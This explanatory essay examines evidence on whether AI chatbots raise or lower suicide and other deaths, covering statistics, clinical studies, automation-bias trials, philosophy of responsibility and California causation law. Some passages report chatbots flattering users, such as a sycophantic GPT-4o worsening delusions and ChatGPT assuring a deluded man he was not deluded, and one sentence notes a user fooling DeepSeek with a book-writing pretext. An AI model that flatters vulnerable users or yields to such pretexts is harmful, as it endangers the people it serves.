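If chatbots raised every user's risk of suicide by 1%, another 900 people would die each year, though each user's annual risk would rise only from 9 in 100,000 to 9.09. A 1% reduction would prevent 900 deaths a year.

The figure of 90,000 assumes that users resemble the world's population, which they don't. The result depends on where users live, because suicide rates vary a lot between regions, and on how old they are. ChatGPT is not meant for children under 13, and very few young children die by suicide. Nearly all suicides occur among the roughly three-quarters of the world's people who are 15 or older, whose rate is about 12 per 100,000.

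| If users had the suicide rate of | Rate per 100,000 | Suicides a year among a billion users | A 1% change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Eastern Mediterranean | 4.0 | 40,000 | 400 |
| The whole world | 8.9 | 89,000 | 890 |
| The European Union | 10.4 | 104,000 | 1,040 |
| Africa | 11.5 | 115,000 | 1,150 |
| People aged 15 and over, worldwide | about 12 | 120,000 | 1,200 |

The calculation also treats the billion users as the same people all year, though some stop using chatbots and others start. Users may also have a higher or lower risk of suicide than other people. A lonely man may talk to ChatGPT every night, while someone with very severe depression may have stopped using his phone. For both reasons, the true number could be higher or lower than the estimate. The number of users has also grown. Press.pl's *OpenAI*, a Polish news report from the autumn of 2026, gives OpenAI's count as about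 1.2 billion people a week, which would raise the estimate from 90,000 to 108,000.

### Why a list of cases would look the same either way

A list such as LLMDeathCount's cannot show whether chatbots increase or reduce the number of deaths. Suppose that in one year chatbots contribute to 1,400 suicides and avert 500, so 900 more people die. If those two figures were swapped, 900 fewer people would die. Reporters and lawyers might find 20 cases either way, because most families never see the chat logs and averted deaths leave nothing to report.

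Some suicides would follow conversations with chatbots even if chatbots had no effect on suicide. Among 90,000 users who died by suicide, many would have mentioned suicide to a chatbot first, as others mention it to a friend or type it into a search engine. Chatbots sometimes reply badly, so some of these logs would contain terrible answers that didn't change the outcome. The number of reported cases may also grow because more people use chatbots or more lawyers are looking for clients.

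### How many users talk to ChatGPT about suicide?

OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was about 1.2 million people. OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of all messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. The second estimate counts messages instead of people and also uses a looser definition.

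To get these numbers, OpenAI defined in detail what counts as a worrying conversation, had outside clinicians review the definitions, and used a detection system to flag matching conversations in real traffic. It called the results an initial analysis and warned that they could change materially as its methods improved.

These conversations are hard to count mainly because they are rare. OpenAI acknowledged that a system sensitive enough to catch a useful share of them will also flag harmless ones. Suppose 1,000 out of a million users are planning suicide, and a detector finds 800 of them but also wrongly flags one in every 1,000 of the other users, or about 1,000 people. The estimate would be 0.18% when the true share was 0.10%, and more than half of the people flagged would not be planning suicide. A detector that missed most of the less obvious cases could instead produce an estimate that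 was too low. OpenAI did not give its system's error rates with its estimate.

Even an exact figure would measure only how often people tell ChatGPT about suicidal plans, not how ChatGPT affects them. With a billion users, 0.15% is 1.5 million people a week, and we would expect about 1,700 users to die by suicide in the same week. WHO says there may be more than 20 attempts for each adult suicide, which would mean about 35,000 attempts a week. So most people who talk about plans do not act on them that week.

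The figure does show how much influence ChatGPT could have. At least 1.5 million different people a year would have such conversations, so ChatGPT would need to change the outcome for at most one in 1,700 of them to add or prevent 900 deaths.

OpenAI's February 2026 update on its mental health work included a new count of weekly users but no new estimate of this share. According to *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026), the company published its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT in October.

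Other estimates of mental health use are far higher because they count something broader. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* reports that surveys in Germany, the UK and the US suggest about 25% to 50% of respondents use LLM chatbots for their mental health. A 2026 study by McBain and colleagues, summarised in Epocrates' *Defining mental health use of AI* (2026), found that most of this use looks like everyday emotional conversation rather than explicit requests for help. Such a survey could include someone who complains to ChatGPT about a bad day at work, but the 0.15% would not.

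### What psychiatric records can show

The Danish search of psychiatric notes mentioned earlier, by Søren Dinesen Østergaard's group at Aarhus University, covered more than ten million notes on nearly 54,000 patients. According to *AI and mental health* (Petrova, 2026), the group searched for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 common misspellings, and found 181 notes on 126 patients. Two researchers read the notes independently and discussed any disagreements.

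Of the 38 cases of possible harm, 11 involved worse delusions. Six involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm, but this group includes patients who had asked a chatbot about methods, so chatbots did not necessarily make all six more suicidal. The researchers also found 32 patients who had used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, for example to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

The counts of 38 for harm and 32 for benefit do not show that chatbots do slightly more harm than good. A pleasant chat on a lonely evening does not offset a worsened delusion, and a psychiatrist is more likely to write down the delusion. The notes also miss most chatbot use, and staff did not routinely ask about it. Only about one patient in 430 had any matching note, though far more of them must have tried ChatGPT by the middle of 2025. Østergaard believes that the study found only "the tip of the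 iceberg", which is equally plausible for harm and benefit.

The notes contained more reports of possible harm over time. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard attributes part of the increase to staff's growing awareness of the technology. The researchers emphasised that they had not shown a direct causal link, because the patients were already ill and might have got worse anyway.

An American study used a similar method but looked for psychosis. *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* searched records at Vanderbilt University Medical Center from December 2022 to April 2026. Three raters judged that 28 of the 73 patients with psychosis and a relevant mention of AI had "AI psychosis". Another 17 had used AI without apparent harm. The other 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded conversations with a chatbot, so a note that mentions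 both ChatGPT and a delusion may have nothing to do with ChatGPT's answers.

In 18 of the 28 cases of AI psychosis, the raters thought the chatbot had amplified an existing problem. Seventeen of the patients were having their first psychotic episode. Most of the cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and the researchers point out that this model was more sycophantic. But the number of ChatGPT users was also growing quickly, so we would expect more cases after that date even if GPT-4o was no worse than the model before it. Psychosis raises the risk of suicide, but the study did not measure suicides.

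### How chatbots answer questions about suicide

McBain and colleagues also ran the RAND study, which put 30 questions about suicide to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The questions ranged from very low risk, such as which American state has the highest suicide rate, to very high risk. The researchers recorded whether each chatbot answered directly or did something else, such as suggesting a hotline. The chatbots regularly refused the riskiest questions and handled the harmless ones well, but they were inconsistent on medium-risk questions.

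A good answer is also hardest to define for questions in the middle. A question about recovering from suicidal thoughts may deserve a direct answer, and a chatbot that offers only a phone number may not help the person. More generally, *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* reports that vignette studies have found chatbots' responses to mental health questions inappropriate by clinical standards.

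Newer models do much better. Recent frontier chatbots almost never failed to recognise a psychiatric emergency when researchers gave them messages with enough clinical detail. In milder cases, they often recommended more urgent care than the person needed. That is usually the safer mistake, but it has a downside if people like Alice Carrier, who was already tired of being sent to crisis lines, learn that mentioning a dark mood always produces the same advice.

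OpenAI's tests also show improvement. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in a new set of long conversations chosen because they were likely to cause failures. In May 2026, it reported that further changes had improved safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases by 39% on GPT-5.5 Instant.

These results are encouraging, but the clinicians who rated answers for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time about whether an answer was desirable. A small difference between two models may therefore reflect who did the rating.

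Tests like these measure what a chatbot writes, but not what the reader then does. A new model that gives half as many bad answers won't necessarily cause half as many deaths. Most bad answers may have no effect, while a few may do nearly all the harm because they reach someone during a crisis. The test messages also come from researchers, who, like the volunteers in the medical tests, are not in danger.

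### Therapy chatbots and people who say a chatbot saved them

The best experimental evidence of a benefit comes from Therabot, a chatbot built at Dartmouth College to provide therapy. In a randomised trial published in 2025, symptoms of depression fell significantly more among its users than among people on a waiting list, according to *Forensic Violations and Therapeutic Shortcomings in the Use of AI Chatbots* (2026). Users also reported a bond with it similar to the one patients have with a human therapist.

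Random assignment makes this good evidence that access to Therabot caused the improvement. A waiting list is a weak comparison, though, because almost any attention may help more than waiting. The trial can't show whether Therabot is better than a self-help book or a phone call from a friend.

The result is also hard to apply to ChatGPT. Specialists designed Therabot for treatment, while the chatbots in the lawsuits were general products that people used as therapists or companions. *Forensic Violations and Therapeutic Shortcomings in the Use of AI Chatbots* makes this distinction and describes the general products as much more worrying. They are far more popular and have no clinician supervising them.

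No trial of this size could measure suicides directly. Among 1,000 people at average risk, we would expect about one suicide in 11 years. Even at ten times that risk, we would expect only about one a year. Relieving depression probably prevents some suicides, but a chatbot could improve the average patient's mood and still be dangerous for a few.

The best-known claim that chatbots have prevented suicides comes from a survey by Bethanie Maples and colleagues of students who used Replika, a companion app. Some of the students said that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. Their accounts are worth taking seriously, because they know their own state of mind better than anyone else does, and a chatbot that is available at 3 am and responds patiently could plausibly get someone through a crisis.

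But they can't know what would have happened without it, and since suicidal crises often pass, many of them would probably have survived anyway. The Belgian widow's belief about Eliza, too, is an honest guess about what would have happened without the chatbot.

The survey is also biased toward benefit, because people who died after using Replika couldn't answer it. This makes it unsuitable for weighing benefit against harm. Lawsuits have the opposite bias, because they come from the families of people who died. Combining the two kinds of evidence doesn't cancel out the biases, since nobody knows how large either is.

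### Why not compare heavy users with everyone else?

Several surveys suggest that people who use chatbots a lot are worse off. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes links between heavier chatbot use and poorer mental health, and the scoping review found that people with signs of dependence on chatbots tend to have more psychiatric symptoms.

Unhappy people may use chatbots more because they are unhappy. As an invented example, suppose that chatbots have no effect on anyone, and that people with severe depression die by suicide at a rate of 100 per 100,000 a year and everyone else at 5. If severely depressed people make up 20% of heavy users but 4% of other people, the suicide rate would be 24 per 100,000 among heavy users and 8.8 among other people.

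- Heavy users: 20% × 100 + 80% × 5 = 24 deaths per 100,000.
- Other people: 4% × 100 + 96% × 5 = 8.8 deaths per 100,000.

Heavy users would die by suicide nearly three times as often, and none of the difference would be due to chatbots.

Researchers can compare people with equally severe depression, but they would also need to account for loneliness, insomnia, unemployment, drinking, earlier suicide attempts and access to a therapist. Heavy use can also be an early symptom of a crisis that would have happened anyway, because a person whose illness is getting worse may start talking to ChatGPT all night.

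Confounding can also hide harm. Many heavy users are programmers or office workers who use chatbots for their jobs, and having a job is associated with a lower risk of suicide. Mixing them with people who use a chatbot as their only friend could make heavy use look safe. Adjusting for too many factors can hide harm too. If chatbots keep people up at night, and the lost sleep makes them suicidal, a study that compares only people who sleep equally well will leave out part of the harm.

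OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a randomised study in which the heaviest ChatGPT users tended to be lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and conversation, but participants largely chose how long to use it, so the finding about heavy use is still a correlation. According to MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, some OpenAI staff thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. Safety researchers had suggested encouraging people to take breaks during very long sessions, and the company did not adopt the idea until months later. The doubts about the study were reasonable, but a reminder to take a break is easy to add and didn't need proof of causation.

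### What national suicide rates can show

If chatbots had a large effect, it might eventually appear in national statistics. The figures so far are mixed, and most are too old to be useful.

In the European Union, 48,370 people died by suicide in 2023, according to Euronews' *World Suicide Prevention Day* (2026). The rate was 10.4 per 100,000, down from 10.6 in 2022 and 12.2 in 2013. The fall of about 2% in ChatGPT's first full year is little evidence that chatbots prevented suicides, because the rate had already been falling by about 1.5% a year. These were the latest figures available in September 2026, and they end before the release of GPT-4o.

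The Americas are the only WHO region where suicide rates have risen over the past two decades, according to PAHO (2026), the WHO's regional office there. Most of that rise happened before ChatGPT existed, so a further rise would not by itself be evidence that chatbots increase suicides.

Global figures are even less useful. The International Association for Suicide Prevention's *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025) reports that deaths rose from 703,000 in 2019 to 727,000 in 2021, while the age-standardised rate fell slightly, from 9.0 to 8.9. Deaths can rise in a growing and ageing population even if nobody's risk has gone up. Both years also predate ChatGPT. About 61% of the world's suicides occur in countries whose death records are too poor to use directly, so WHO estimates their rates with statistical models. These estimates could easily miss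 a change of 1%. Even good records list some suicides as accidents or deaths of undetermined intent.

Young people are a better group to watch, because they were early users of chatbots and suicide is one of their leading causes of death. In the United States, the suicide rate among people aged 15 to 24 fell by about 9% between 2021 and 2022, according to provisional figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, so it can't have caused that fall. The rate then changed little in 2023.

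Youth suicides stopped declining but did not jump, and neither fact shows whether chatbots are harmful. The suicide rate also depends on the economy, drugs, access to treatment and the after-effects of the pandemic, and nobody knows what it would have been without chatbots. The flat rate in 2023 does make a sudden, very large effect unlikely, at least for the chatbots of that year and the way people used them.

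Chance variation alone could hide a small effect. About 6,000 Americans aged 15 to 24 die by suicide each year. Random variation in a count of that size is typically about its square root, or 77 deaths. If everyone in that age group used a chatbot and it raised their risk by 1%, about 60 more would die each year.

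## When a person acts on a model's output, who or what caused the harm?

In the invented hospital case, the model's error and the doctor's error both caused the patient's death, because avoiding either one would have prevented it. Identifying the causes of a harm therefore doesn't settle who is to blame. Someone is morally responsible for a harm if others can fairly blame them for it or demand an explanation from them.

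Some writers blame the people and institutions that chose the decision-making process. Others argue that a model can be a contributing cause even when a person approves its output. Others think that for some harms, nobody is fully responsible. These views can partly overlap, since a military could be to blame for a careless process in which a model also contributed to the harm.

### Blame for the process

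Crootof (2026) argues in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* that the deaths at Minab came from a bad way of choosing targets. Her first premise is that American forces made similar mistakes long before anyone suspected Claude. A 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan killed at least 42 people, and a 2021 strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. In both cases, she writes, the operators read ambiguous information as evidence that they had found a legitimate target.

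Crootof's second premise is that AI adds new risks, but careful design can reduce most of them. Her third is that the Pentagon already knew how to reduce them. Experts who studied more than 2,000 incidents found that misidentification caused half of the civilian harm cases in Afghanistan. The department then hired about 166 people to reduce such harm, but under Hegseth it eliminated their positions. Crootof concludes that the leaders who made these choices are responsible, whether or not AI played a part.

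In an interview for the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), researcher Marta Bo says that military planners choose the data a targeting platform uses, and that the platform can flag old data and prompt further checks. If planners used outdated maps without these checks, she argues, they failed to take feasible precautions.

This argument fits what is publicly known about Minab, where the error was in an old database. But AI may still have made a difference. Crootof herself warns that AI can "supercharge accidents in war" by multiplying old errors and adding new ones. If a careless military would kill fewer people with slower software, the software helps explain the deaths, even if the commanders deserve all the blame.

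Holding an institution responsible may also mean that nobody has to answer for the harm. Crootof acknowledges that war crimes law generally requires wilful conduct, and that victims of accidents have no reliable legal remedy. She wants new mechanisms to compensate them, which would also give militaries a reason to be more careful.

### How a model can contribute

The argument for calling a model a contributing cause is that a person's decision depends on the options she knows about, the time she has and what she believes, and a model can change all three. A ranked list shows her some options and leaves out others, fast software gives her less time before the next decision, and a fluent summary can make her more confident than the evidence justifies. Crootof adds that operators may feel fewer qualms if they can hand a hard moral decision to a machine.

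Maps, colleagues and databases also influence people's decisions, and commanders set the pace. Anthony King, in a passage from his book *AI, Automation, and War* quoted by Defense One, complains that much writing on the subject ignores the organisations that use AI. This is a good reason not to treat the model as the only cause. But a wrong map can also contribute to a death, and a model's influence isn't necessarily small just because there are others. To measure it, researchers have to change the model's output and see whether people's decisions change.

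### The USS Vincennes

Crootof's main historical example of automation bias is the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz on 3 July 1988 and killed all 290 people on board. By her account, the ship's Aegis combat system gave the airliner the icon of an Iranian fighter jet, and the crew fired despite contradictory data, such as the size of the plane, which was twice that of a fighter.

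The official inquiry, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), reports that Aegis worked as designed and that its data showed the aircraft climbing throughout. The radar operators had no way to tell how big the aircraft was. A crew member mistakenly linked a military identification signal, probably from a plane on the ground, to the airliner and announced that it was an F-14 fighter. Others then reported that it was descending, as an attacker might.

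The investigators thought that the captain, Will Rogers, might not have fired if he had relied only on his system's data. He had about three minutes and 40 seconds to decide, during a gunfight with Iranian boats. Their explanation was "scenario fulfillment", meaning that a crew member who expected an attack unconsciously distorted the information to fit that expectation.

The military was investigating itself and had an interest in defending an expensive weapon system. But recorded data from the ship support the finding that the plane was climbing.

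The design of Aegis may still have contributed. According to *The Fog of War*, a US Navy history (Cox, 2018), the computer had given the airliner a new track number and assigned its old one to an American jet. When Rogers asked about the old number, he was correctly told that the plane was descending, but that plane was the jet, not the airliner. The inquiry suggested instead that a crew member may have confused range with altitude. It recommended that the Navy consider showing altitude on the ship's large screens, where the captain could see it directly.

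Commander David Carlson, on another ship, the USS Sides, judged from his own radar that the aircraft was a civilian airliner. He didn't tell the Vincennes, Cox writes, because he assumed that Aegis gave its crew a better picture than he had. His assumption is the clearest sign of too much trust in the machine. The shootdown is better evidence that people under pressure can misread a complicated system than that they will follow a machine's wrong output.

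### Doctors who received wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial, provides more direct evidence about LLMs. In the trial, 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could choose to consult recommendations from GPT-4o as well as their usual resources.

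The researchers randomly assigned half of the physicians to a group whose recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

| Result | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

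These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the cases in the second group had no errors. If the physicians got 90.5% of those unaltered cases right, like the other group, they must have got about 62% of the altered cases right to average 76.1% overall. The errors would then have changed the first-choice diagnosis in about 29 of every 100 altered cases.

NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so some physicians probably avoided the errors by not looking at the advice.

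The trial had no group that worked without AI, so part of the difference may come from losing good advice rather than being harmed by bad advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports another experiment, in which wrong AI advice made 223 health professionals less accurate than they were without AI, while correct advice helped them a great deal.

Experience reduces people's tendency to follow wrong suggestions but does not eliminate it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The study did not use an LLM, and the first ten suggestions were all correct, which would have encouraged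 trust.

People may be more careful with real patients, but they still accept some wrong output. In a study cited in *Black Box Warning*, clinicians accepted a computer's incorrect diagnosis of an irregular heart rhythm in a quarter of cases and gave patients unnecessary drugs in 10%.

### Does it matter that a human made the final decision?

Companies and governments often answer criticism of AI by saying that a human made the final decision. In the Pakistani trial, physicians did so in every case and could ignore GPT-4o. They still got most of the altered cases right, but by the estimate above, changing GPT-4o's advice changed about three in ten of their diagnoses.

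The same figures help answer the but-for question. In 100 altered cases, the physicians would have made about 38 wrong diagnoses, including nine or ten that they would have made even with correct advice. So about three-quarters of the wrong diagnoses would not have happened without the inserted errors. If a doctor in such a trial follows bad advice to a wrong diagnosis, the advice is probably a but-for cause of the mistake, though the doctor's failure to question it is another.

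Suppose a hospital uses a model on 10,000 cases, and 1% of the model's recommendations are wrong. If the hospital's doctors respond as those in the trial did, the 100 wrong recommendations will lead to about 29 extra wrong diagnoses. A doctor who could have rejected the recommendation will have signed each of these diagnoses, but the hospital could have predicted roughly how many there would be.

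This is only an illustration, because the trial was small, used written cases, and tested errors the researchers had chosen. Real errors may be easier or harder to notice. Clinicians can also trust a model too little, as in the Kenyan trial, where they often did not act on good advice.

The results still make it hard to defend a system whose main safeguard is a signature. A doctor may deserve blame for accepting a bad recommendation without checking it, but a hospital that knows its doctors will miss many errors and gives them no time to check shares that blame. Asking the model to explain itself may not be enough, because explanations do not reliably reduce automation bias and can make people trust wrong advice more, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

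### Can a harm be nobody's fault?

The idea of a responsibility gap comes from the philosopher Andreas Matthias. As Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* in 2004:

1. People are responsible only for things they can know enough about and control.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. If a candle burns down a house in normal use, the person who lit it is responsible. If it explodes, the manufacturer is.
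3. A machine that learns while in use can behave in ways that neither its manufacturer nor its operator could have predicted.
4. Some of its actions are therefore ones for which neither can fairly take responsibility.

One of his examples is a lift that learns from the traffic in an office building and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory.

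Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in 2007. In his scenario, described in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Sparrow argues that it would be unfair to blame programmers who could not foresee the attack or a commander who did not order it, and that punishing the machine would make no sense.

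But someone chose to deploy the aircraft. A drunk driver doesn't choose which pedestrian to hit, but he is responsible because he chose to drive. Similarly, a commander who launches a weapon he knows he can't predict is responsible for taking that risk. Matthias partly accepts this, since he says a lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without adequate warnings.

This reply is convincing when the decision to deploy was reckless, but weaker when a deployer tested the system carefully, warned its users, watched for problems and still could not prevent a rare death. In that case there may be nobody to blame, as in some ordinary accidents. Matthias notes that society often spreads the cost of accidents through taxes and insurance, so a victim could receive compensation even if nobody was at fault.

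Philosophers still disagree about how serious the problem is. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) distinguishes "fatalists", who think the gap can't be closed, from "deflationists", who think existing institutions can deal with it. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) finds no consensus on how to resolve the moral question.

The argument fits the documented LLM cases less well than it fits Sparrow's aircraft. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) attributes the difficulty to autonomous systems that may have no human operator, but in the war, insurance, medical and suicide cases, a person acted after the software produced its output. A chatbot also doesn't normally change its underlying settings during a conversation.

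Developers can know which kinds of error to expect from a model without being able to predict every sentence it writes. After OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update, it had good reason to test how the model responded to people in despair, even though it could not have predicted the exact words that ChatGPT would write to Alice Carrier.

People can also create a responsibility gap without a learning machine. The Vincennes inquiry identified serious errors but found no culpable conduct by the crew, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff held Iran principally responsible.

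### Many hands and the moral crumple zone

Responsibility can also become unclear because many people were involved. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) defines this "many hands" problem in business as a bad outcome for which no individual is clearly responsible. Unlike in a responsibility gap, where nobody had enough control, the people involved had enough control between them, but each can blame someone else.

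The Therac-25, a computerised radiotherapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes how the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum used the case to show that the involvement of many programmers and executives can obscure individual responsibility.

Each person's responsibility does not have to shrink as more people share it. If two guards each neglect to lock the same door, neither is excused by the other's failure. In practice, it is hard to find out who did what. *Find the Gap* adds that people inside large organisations can rarely be held to account by those they harm.

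When responsibility for a complex system is spread out like this, blame may fall on whoever was closest. Elish calls this person the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology.

Her examples include Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the sensors that measured the plane's speed, and the autopilot switched off, leaving the pilots to fly. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it, and the plane stalled. American headlines focused on the pilots' mistakes. But Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors, though not yet on this plane. The pilots had also spent most of their careers watching computers fly, so they had little practice at handling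 an emergency without the autopilot.

After a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the local police chief suggested that the company was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Investigators later found that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that the car's automatic braking was disabled in self-driving mode.

Operators sometimes deserve much of the blame. The Air France pilots should have known how to recover from a stall, and the Uber driver was looking down. The idea of a crumple zone is useful only when there is evidence that the operator had less control than the public assumes. It also doesn't predict every case. The Therac-25's operators could not see that the machine had malfunctioned, and blame fell on the manufacturer.

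Doctors who sign AI-written notes could easily be blamed for the model's errors, because the record will show their signatures but perhaps not how little time the hospital gave them to check the notes.

### A strike officer, a claims reviewer and a chatbot user

Elish compares operators by the information they had and their authority to act on it. We can compare three people who might act on a model's output by these two factors and by how much time they have.

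| | Strike officer | Claims reviewer | Lone chatbot user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | From seconds to days. One Israeli officer described 20 seconds per target | Often hours or days, but a lawsuit alleges that Cigna's doctors denied about one claim a second | Often weeks, but perhaps only minutes in a crisis |
| Information | Satellite images, intelligence files and specialist colleagues, though some of the data may be old or wrong | The medical file, the insurer's criteria and the patient's own doctor | Their own symptoms and whatever they look up, usually without medical training |
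| Power to refuse | Can object or ask for another check, within a chain of command | Can approve the care, but may be under pressure from an employer | Can ignore the answer or close the app without anyone's permission |

There are several reasons to think the developer's share of responsibility is usually larger with chatbots than in war or insurance. This is despite the fact that the chatbot user often has the most time and needs nobody's permission to refuse, which might suggest that the user bears the most responsibility and the developer the least.

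Fewer other people are involved when someone uses ChatGPT at home than in a missile strike or an insurance decision. Before a strike, analysts, lawyers and commanders all have a chance to catch an error, and the military decides how to use the software. In insurance, the company chooses the software and sets the targets, and a patient can appeal to an independent reviewer. With ChatGPT, OpenAI is both developer and deployer. It trained the model, wrote its instructions, turned on its memory and decided what should happen when a user mentions suicide. If Crootof is right that blame belongs with whoever designed the process, it belongs largely with OpenAI in this case.

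The developer also has much more information. OpenAI can search its conversations for signs of danger and has test results that users never see. By contrast, Anthropic's chief executive says the company does not know how the military used Claude in Iran.

Users can be less able to refuse a model's advice than they seem. Stein-Erik Soelberg could have closed ChatGPT at any time, but he was deluded, and its replies assured him that he was not. Youth can also make refusing harder, and Adam Raine was 16. Even physicians trained in AI often failed to reject bad advice, so there is little reason to expect a frightened or suicidal person to do better.

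A warning that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care is only a partial safeguard. It makes the user responsible for catching errors, although he may have turned to ChatGPT because he couldn't judge the problem himself. If he dies and the company cites its terms of service, it shifts blame onto him for an error he may have been unable to recognize, making him a "moral crumple zone".

A developer is less responsible when a user deceives its chatbot in order to hurt someone, as Tristan Roberts did before he murdered his mother. It is still fair to ask DeepSeek why his claim to be writing a book worked, but Roberts is mainly responsible for the murder.

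## How do courts decide whether a chatbot caused a death?

As of early December 2026, no American court is known to have decided at trial whether a chatbot caused a death. Judges have ruled on earlier questions, such as whether a chatbot app counts as a product. Many families will find it hardest to prove that the person would have lived if the chatbot had behaved better.

### What a family has to prove

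In a wrongful-death suit, relatives claim compensation for what the death cost them. They often add a survival action, which is the claim the dead person could have brought if still alive. The family must normally show that each of four things is more likely than not:

1. Duty: the company had a legal obligation to guard against this kind of harm.
2. Breach or defect: the company was careless, or its product was defective. Under strict product liability, a defect can be enough even if the company was careful.
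3. Cause in fact: the death would not have happened without the carelessness or defect.
4. Legal cause: the link is close enough for it to be fair to hold the company liable. A harm that nobody could have foreseen usually fails here.

Cause in fact is close to the fourth of the tests used so far. As in the invented hospital case, the court compares what happened with what would have happened if the software had worked properly, not if it hadn't existed. If Adam Raine's parents argue that ChatGPT should have ended the conversation when he described his plans, the court has to decide whether he would have lived if it had.

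A case can be easier to prove when the court compares the chatbot with a safer one rather than with no chatbot at all. Without any chatbot, Adam might have told nobody, whereas a safer one might have persuaded him to wake his parents.

### California's "substantial factor" test

Most of the suits against OpenAI are in California, where juries decide causation by asking whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. The state's Supreme Court adopted this test for negligence cases in *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991), a case about a 12-year-old boy who drowned on a trip with another family. The article *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) applies the test to chatbots.

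Under the standard jury instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025), jurors decide whether a reasonable person would think the conduct contributed to the harm. The contribution must be more than "remote or trivial", but it doesn't have to be the only cause.

The substantial-factor test is usually no easier to meet than the but-for test, because the instruction adds that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it. Courts leave that sentence out when either of two causes would have been enough on its own, as with the two fires.

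Under a companion instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 431. Causation* (2025), a negligent defendant can't avoid responsibility just because another person, condition or event was also a substantial factor in the harm. So evidence that someone was already depressed defeats a claim only if it leaves the jury unconvinced that the person would have lived had the defendant not been negligent.

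This threshold makes compensation all or nothing. If jurors think there is a 60% chance that a man would have lived had the chatbot replied well, his family wins on this point and can recover full damages. If they put the chance at 40%, the family gets nothing, even though the chatbot may have taken away a real chance of survival. California's courts have refused to compensate patients' families for a lost chance below 50%, and they would probably treat chatbot cases the same way. A verdict for the company may therefore mean only that the family's evidence fell short of the threshold.

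### Does suicide break the chain of causation?

Traditionally, American courts treated suicide as a "superseding" cause, a later event that cuts off the liability of anyone who contributed to the death. Hemphill (2021), in *The Suicide Rule*, traces this to the idea that the person who died had made a choice. Under this rule, a family could prove that a company's carelessness led to a suicide and still lose, because the court would not treat the carelessness as the legal cause of the death.

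In a tentative ruling summarising California law, Judge Crowley (2022) distinguished between failing to prevent a suicide and causing one. Normally, only those with custody of a person or substantial control over them, such as a jail or hospital, have a duty to prevent that person's suicide. But everyone has a duty not to cause a suicide, and someone whose negligence produces an "uncontrollable impulse" to die can be liable.

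The rule about impulses comes from *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), in which the widow and children of Justin Tate alleged that the defendants drove him to suicide with threats and accusations. The court held that a family doesn't need to prove an uncontrollable impulse if the defendant meant to cause serious distress and that distress was a substantial factor in the suicide.

The test for negligence is demanding. Under a jury instruction quoted by the California Court of Appeal in *Grant v. F. P. Lathrop Constr. Co.* (1978), a defendant was not liable for a suicide if the person understood what suicide meant and had the power to stop himself, because his act was then an independent force.

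A third exception covers suicides that the defendant could have foreseen. The law firm Horvitz & Levy describes a case in which a man named Green died by suicide at a facility called Lighthouse. The jury assigned 65% of the negligence to Lighthouse and 35% to Green, and set damages at $3.9 million. Lighthouse argued that the suicide was a superseding cause. The appeal court disagreed, because the jury could not have found Lighthouse negligent without also finding the suicide foreseeable.

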